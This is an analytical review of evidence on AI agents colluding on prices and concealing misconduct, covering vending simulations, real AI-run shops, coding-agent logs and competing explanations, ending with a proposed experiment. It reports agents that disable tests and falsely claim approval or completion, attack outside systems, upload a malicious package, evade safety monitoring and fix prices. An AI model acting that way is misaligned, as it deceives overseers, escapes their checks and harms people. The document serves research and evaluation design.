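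Replay's largest error involved "calculator hacking", a small deception in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay missed most of the calculator hacking because of a technical mismatch, even though it used real users' words and there was almost no evaluation awareness.

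Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A program comparing real and imitated runs mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original run, the matching version of the code and other records, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

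Replaying recorded interactions works less well for testing price collusion. A cartel develops over many rounds in which each seller reacts to the others, and the competitors in a recording can't react to a new agent's offer. An evaluator could still replay a single decision, such as how to answer a real competitor's email about prices. But to see whether an agreement lasted, the evaluator would have to simulate the competitor, so the test would again depend on how realistic the simulation was.

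### Rare failures at scale

If all six conditions matched and an agent fixed prices in 1 of every 100,000 runs, a dozen test runs would have about a 0.012% chance of including any price fixing. Over 10 million runs for customers, the agent would fix prices about 100 times.

The dozen clean runs are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with any misconduct rate up to about 22%. If misconduct occurred in 1 in 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A solo vending year with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so those runs would cost roughly $143 million.

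Replay costs much less per run, but it can also miss rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If price-fixing occurred in 1 in 100,000 runs overall, and only in the 1% of runs in which a competitor got in touch, the rate in those runs would be 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 of them would probably be enough to find a case. However, the evaluator has to know which kinds of runs are likely to contain failures, and a new kind of failure may occur in others.

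The figure of 100 cases is also only an average. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and agents can influence each other, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, so a rare failure might not appear for months and then appear hundreds of times in a week.

### What agents have done in real shops

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, were close to those in the simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model tended to charge too little, which is nearly the opposite of a cartel member's fault. It gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them, gave some items away, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15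 online. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a piece of fruit.

The results differed from the simulations partly because the model was older and partly because the customers behaved differently. Simulated customers only decide whether to buy at a given price, while Anthropic's employees haggled, joked and tried to make the shopkeeper misbehave.

Project Vend provides almost no evidence about collusion because the agent had no opportunity to collude. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon staff played the wholesalers. The agent's nearest competitor was an employee fridge that offered the same cola for free.

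Andon has since opened larger businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, and a café in Sweden that passed a labour inspection. These businesses have real competitors, and the article doesn't report that the agents contacted them about prices. But the article isn't an audit of the agents' messages, so it is only weak evidence that no such contact occurred.

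Lichtenberg's account does include a false record. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to obtain items for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before. Someone who saw only the notes couldn't have told whether the agent was confused or concealing something. This looks more like confusion under a heavy load, since the agent gained nothing from the false notes and they nearly caused it to fail.

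There appears to be no documented case of language-model agents agreeing on prices with each other in a real market, but this offers limited reassurance. Few competing firms are known to have given such agents control of both their prices and their email, and those that have done so have no reason to publish the logs. Even published logs would contain no agreement if the agents kept prices high without exchanging messages.

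### Concealment in working agents

Evidence of concealment in deployment is better, because developers and researchers can read coding agents' records. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents working inside OpenAI and what the monitors have found. This monitoring covers real work, but the company decides what to publish.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to search records of 8,600 real coding sessions from outside the large developers. It looked for "monitor evasion", which meant weakening a check or review without the user's permission, and "overselling", which meant making misleading or overconfident statements about the work. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

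| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Roughly 95 sessions in the public collection involve severe monitor evasion. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their code. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. In one case of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had finished converting the tests. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its summary to the user.

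These cases show that agents sometimes hide things from users in ordinary work, without an evaluator tempting them. The 1.9% is not a rate of concealment, because an agent can openly remove a check that is slowing the work down, or oversell out of overconfidence. Zhang's categories also can't include anything that an agent kept out of the transcript.

The method used on the public sessions found almost nothing in Transluce's own sessions, so the behaviour must depend heavily on the models, the tasks or the way people use the agents. Zhang warns against comparing models with these data, because each model handled a different, non-random share of the work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, it found a rate of 0.063% for severe misconduct by Astra, one-thirtieth of the public figure, though it used a different definition. None of these numbers can serve as the general rate for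 working agents.

### Older pricing software

Simpler pricing programs have been used in real markets for longer than AI agents. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. The sellers had made the agreement themselves and used pricing software to carry it out, so the case is not evidence about whether programs collude without being told to.

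Evidence for that possibility first came from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, in the same small market that most later experiments on language models used. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Keppo and colleagues later paired Q-learning programs with a language model.

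Critics could reasonably doubt that the programs would collude outside a simulation, because they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do so. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market by studying German petrol stations. The stations must report their price changes to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

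Profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, by about 28% in an early version of the study. This pattern is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software was just better at predicting demand, because better predictions should also have helped a station with no rivals or with a rival that still set prices by hand. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

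The study still doesn't prove that the programs colluded. Assad and colleagues could not see the software or force a station to cut its price, so they could not test whether anyone was enforcing the higher margins. Stations that bought from the same supplier might also have received similar pricing rules. Because stations do not adopt software at random, the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

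The measured effect was also much smaller in deployment. Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, which raised their margin over their $1 cost by about 70%. Margins at petrol stations rose by 28%. The comparison is loose, because the stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price before they bought the software.

The petrol station study shows that a worrying result in a simulated market can precede a similar pattern in a real one. It doesn't show how often or by what mechanism this would happen with language models, which reach high prices in a different way. A Q-learning program needs a very large number of trials to reach them, while GPT-4 did so within 300 rounds, using what it had learned from text before it set any prices. Language models can also propose a cartel in an email, or refuse one because it is illegal,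 which the petrol software presumably could not do. The study is therefore relevant to tacit collusion, but hardly at all to the explicit agreements in the vending games.

A similar study of language models would need data on when each competing seller began using an agent to set its prices, and which model the agent used. Public price data could then show whether margins rose, but finding an explicit agreement would also require the agents' messages.

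## Competing explanations of the behaviour

Five explanations could account for agents that fix prices or hide misconduct. An agent may be following an instruction to maximise profit, or treating the test as a game. It may put avoiding detection ahead of avoiding harm. Its training may have rewarded it for satisfying scorers, or it may be imitating businesspeople or the agents around it. Several could be true of the same agent, but they call for different remedies. Whoever deploys the agent can rewrite its instructions, but only a developer can change the model's training.

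### Following an instruction to maximise profit

One explanation is that the agent does what its prompt asks and observes only the limits the prompt states. If so, a clear prohibition should end the misconduct, whether or not anyone is monitoring the agent.

Models are obedient. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents*, the agent that received nearly all the sanctions had a profile with instructions to create conflict. In its reasoning, it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

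A hint about what the organisation wants may be enough to make a model misreport facts. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models fill in records such as tax reports and medical claims. When the prompt implied an internal way of reporting that conflicted with the facts, the average share of distorted records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Conditions that changed only the stakes, such as an incentive, had mixed effects. The models responded more consistently to the implied reporting practice than to changes in the stakes, which doesn't fit Becker's account of crime well.

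But prohibitions often fail. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes five models playing games, such as Wordle, with planted ways to cheat. Some cheating continued even when the prompt forbade it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning and then ignore it. The ExploitGym agents also had an explicit rule about which weakness to use. Perhaps they ranked the instruction to capture the flag above the rule about how to capture it, but the most likely source of that ranking is training.

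### Treating the test as a game

An agent may collude on prices and hide it from monitors because it believes no real people can be hurt. If so, convincing evidence of real victims should stop the misconduct, even if the instruction and scoring stay the same.

Fable 5's remark that its customers were "part of the simulation anyway" fits this explanation. In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon's co-founder replies that the models' situation differs from that of people playing video games. Models are less clearly able than people to tell a simulation from reality reliably enough for the difference to limit what they do.

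Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, which were separate from AISI's, give that reply some support. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later used edited re-runs like those of AISI's researchers and found that making a simulation look less likely did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did. The model stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

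Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same tool outputs one at a time, without the task history, and were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning during the incident was biased towards justifying its actions. It considers Fable 5's price-fixing a milder example of the same bias.

Claude Opus 4.7 fits the game explanation even less well. It recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Permission seems to have affected its behaviour more than whether the target was real.

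### Avoiding detection more than harm

After testing Fable 5, Andon Labs suggested that the model's limits depend on how detectable an act is rather than how much harm it would do in the real world. The model lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, which seemed more benign to the lab than some of what the model did do. The lab called this reading "speculative" and cautioned against over-reading one evaluation.

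If the hypothesis is correct, misconduct should rise as detection becomes less likely, provided the harm stays the same. Increasing the harm without changing the chance of detection should make little difference.

The refusal to commit insurance fraud is weak evidence for it, because fraud and price-fixing differ in several other ways:

- Severity could explain the refusal if Fable 5 regards fraud as worse than price-fixing. Andon disagrees with that ranking, and a cartel can overcharge every customer while a false claim costs one insurer. But the model's ranking is what matters here, and nobody has measured it.
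- Legality doesn't separate the two in law, since both are crimes in the United States. It may separate them in the model's reasoning. Fable 5 wrote at one point that it was unsure whether explicit coordination would violate competition rules, and a false insurance claim leaves much less room for doubt.
- Training on familiar crimes is perhaps the simplest alternative. Developers train models to refuse recognisable requests for help with fraud, and Andon was actively trying to get Fable 5 to commit it. The cartels were the model's own idea. A model that has learned to refuse requests could turn down a suggested crime and still arrive at another one unprompted.

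The detectability hypothesis also does not explain the cartels well. Andon describes tacit collusion as harder to flag than outright fraud, but Fable 5 proposed its cartels by email, which gave a competitor written evidence. An agent mainly concerned with avoiding detection would have raised its price without contacting the competitor.

NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which the model rejected a cartel invitation, saying "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The model may have been trying to avoid detection, since matching leaves no agreement for anyone to find, but respect for the law explains the behaviour equally well, because such matching is usually legal.

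Evidence from other models is mixed. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, agents broke the rule on certified vendors 6,743 times and mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of those cases. Agents trying to avoid detection would have kept quiet. Yet some of the same models reacted strongly to news of enforcement. Under a weak penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. The increase could reflect fear of detection, or the model could have inferred from the news what companies normally do.

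A tendency to avoid detection could also come from training. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying is, in training, equivalent to a penalty for getting caught lying, because the scorer penalises only the lies it detects, so the model ends up avoiding detection. The detectability hypothesis would then describe one result of training on imperfect scorers.

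### Training that rewards satisfying scorers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gives a version of this account in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). He describes training in two stages. A model first learns to imitate human text, then learns by trial and error, as training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some of the reward comes from human raters, or from AI systems that predict what the raters would like. Raters can miss things and be swayed by flattery, so a model can earn the reward without behaving as its developers intended. After training, it continues to act as if rewards were still coming.

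Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback, described a similar worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia, he is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

If this account is right, an agent will act on its beliefs about the scorer, even against the wishes of its user or developer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents taught one copy that the scorer prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and taught the other copy the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the first style. If the first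 copy used it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the scorer's favour.

In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, the gap grew with more trial-and-error training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The researchers repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then received work it could complete only with that tool. The model's belief about what the scorer rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. These versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect is in released models.

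In a second experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside systems in simulations of the 2026 incidents and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests with no clear scorer and nothing to gain from misconduct, as the account predicts.

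This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the models behind the real incidents. Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) makes the same point about concealment at OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident does not establish that training against a monitor favoured agents that hide what they do.

Hochberg offers a way to check, using a model of training in which a developer withholds the reward from any cheating that a monitor detects. Whether the agent conceals its cheating depends on how likely it thinks the task is to be impossible. Suppose success earns 1 point and honest effort subtracts 0.2. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. Cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05. Open cheating is then worth 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15, and hidden cheating is worth 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. If w is the agent's estimate of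 the chance that the task is impossible, honest work is worth 0.8(1 − w), which falls below 0.6 once w passes 25%.

Hochberg's model predicts that agents will conceal cheating mainly on tasks they doubt they can solve. The tasks discussed on the ExploitGym message board fit that pattern, but almost any explanation would predict more cheating on impossible tasks. The model also predicts that rewarding agents for reporting impossible tasks can remove the advantage of hidden cheating. In this example, the reward for a correct report would have to exceed 0.6. OpenAI has said it will reward such reports, so later models may provide a test of this prediction.

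### Does scorer training explain price agreements?

The scorer account fits falsified records closely, because their stated purpose was to deceive a scorer, but it fits price agreements less closely. The vending tests score a model by its bank balance, so a model that joins a cartel has nothing to hide from the scorer and colludes only to raise its balance. The account therefore explains cartels if the model has learned to pursue whatever number a test measures.

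Score-seeking is hard to tell apart from instruction-following here because Andon's prompt asks for the same thing the scorer measures. A test could separate them by forbidding price agreements in the prompt while making clear that only the balance counts towards the score. An agent that follows instructions would then stop colluding, while one that pursues the score would continue.

The account also does not easily explain why Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but refused to fix prices. Training may plausibly have penalised price-fixing without penalising the lies, but an explanation that can assume a different training history for every result is hard to prove wrong. Petersson's second-hand remark about Opus 4.8 is a start, but more evidence about what the training contained would help.

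### Imitating businesses or following peers

The remaining explanation has two versions. In one, the agent plays a businessperson, a role it learned from human text. Bengio notes that people with goals wrote that text, so a model that imitates it picks up the goals too. Phrases such as "market stabilization" and "premium positioning" sound like a manager's. If this version is right, changing the role should change the conduct. An agent told that it runs a charity's vending machine should collude less, even if it is still scored on its bank balance.

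The other explanation is that agents go along with the agents around them. METR found that of 533 agents active on the message board as the Hugging Face attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some also risked their own tasks for the group. OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate, so training may have rewarded following peers.

Agents also seem to follow more readily than they bargain. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that agents making decisions in pairs moved towards their partner's choices about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. Such an agent would be easy to recruit into a cartel. Opus 4.8 similarly tends to accept proposals without making any.

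Following peers can't explain the behaviour of the agent that goes first. Fable 5 started its cartels, and one agent had to post the first message on the board. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation, or why Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single agent working alone.

### What stated reasoning proves about motive

Much of the evidence for all five explanations comes from what models write before they act. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now regrets making such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. In later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

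A model can also justify something it would have done anyway. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models that were trained to behave one way and then instructed to behave another. The models wrote plausible reasons for continuing as trained. Such reasons can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

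A model's stated reasoning is much better evidence of what it knew than of why it acted. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was illegal, so ignorance of the law can't fully explain its later conduct. If an agent writes that it will ignore refund requests because there is no penalty, an evaluator can add a penalty and see whether the agent starts paying refunds. If it doesn't, the lack of a penalty was probably not the main reason it ignored them.

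### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that researchers read too much into such behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues made this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) about research on "scheming", or the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which they say relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory. Herbert Terrace, who led a well-known project with the chimpanzee Nim, eventually concluded from video recordings that many of Nim's signs were imitations of its teachers or responses to their prompting.

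Much of this applies to the vending tests, which have few runs and striking quotations. Andon also writes that models "want" to misbehave when training rewards it but do not want to think of themselves as bad. Counts of cartels can't support a claim about what models want. A more cautious claim is that models repeat conduct that training rewarded, and often write a justification first.

A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), also found weaknesses in controlled studies. It reported a consistent but weak positive signal from two earlier studies of cheating by models. It rated one of them only "weakly plausible", partly because of questionable prompts and an imprecise definition of the behaviour. In the other, models learned to cheat under artificial training conditions that may not arise naturally.

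Bengio defends words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, much as people say a plant seeks sunlight, and does not claim that the systems have experiences. This defence works when the shorthand leads to a prediction that could fail. "The agent avoids detection" leads to one, because an evaluator can change the chance of detection and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Andon's remark about how models want to see themselves does not seem to lead to such a prediction, and nobody has proposed a test of it.

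The evidence has also improved since Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a model that held opposite beliefs, and the Hacker-Opus study compared a model with its earlier version. Neither relies on a striking quotation. The critique is therefore weaker against the claim that training can make a model's honesty depend on its scorer, though it is still strong against claims about why Fable 5 fixed prices. It also has little bearing on whether the incidents were harmful, since agents broke into Hugging Face's servers whatever their motives were.

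### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment appears to have varied detectability and harm independently. Okamoto and colleagues came close, but in their test the chance of an audit rose with the size of the fine, and the harm never changed.

A better experiment could start from saved points in many different vending runs. At each point, a rival proposes a price floor, and the agent decides whether to accept. The instruction, the extra profit and the penalty for getting caught would be the same every time. Two things would vary:

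- Detectability: a regulator either receives copies of the agents' messages or has no access to them. The regulator must have no influence on the agent's score. Otherwise, the experiment could not distinguish avoiding detection from satisfying a scorer.
- Harm: the customers are either office workers whose employer refunds their drinks, or hospital patients who pay for necessities themselves and have nowhere else to shop.

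This gives four combinations. The table shows what each explanation predicts and a further change that would test it. The last row describes an agent that cares about harm, for comparison.

| Explanation | If detection is less likely | If the harm is greater | A further change that should reduce collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | No change | No change | Forbid price agreements |
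| Treats it as a game | No change | No change | Give convincing evidence that customers are real |
| Avoids detection | More collusion | Little change | Raise the penalty |
| Satisfies the scorer | No change | No change | Have the scorer check for collusion |
| Imitates businesses or peers | Depends on the role or peers | Depends on the role or peers | Show rivals refusing |
| Avoids harm | No change | Less collusion | None needed |

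Researchers could test the influence of peers by adapting the design of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), in which agents saw a working cheat either as an unattributed snippet or as a teammate's accepted submission. A pricing test could present the same price floor either as an idea in the agent's notes or as something other sellers had already agreed to.

With 40 decisions in each combination, or 160 per model, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a rise in collusion from 20% to 40% when collusion is less likely to be caught. Each trial needs only one decision, so it should cost far less than a full vending year.

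The agent should learn about the regulator from ordinary details, such as a notice in its email system. A prominent warning might reveal what the test is about, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing this can be enough to change behaviour. Researchers should also have separate copies of the model estimate the chance of detection and the harm in each version, to confirm that the estimates change as intended. They could then test concealment as well by recording whether agents that colluded disclosed it in their final reports.

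Repeating the experiment with insurance fraud would test Andon's hypothesis most directly. The researchers would match the fraud to the price agreement on profit, harm and the chance of detection, and a rival would propose both. If Fable 5 still fixed prices and refused the fraud, the chance of detection could not explain the difference. Legality or training on familiar crimes would then be more likely explanations. Testing a third offence, as illegal as fraud but much less familiar, could help to distinguish between them.
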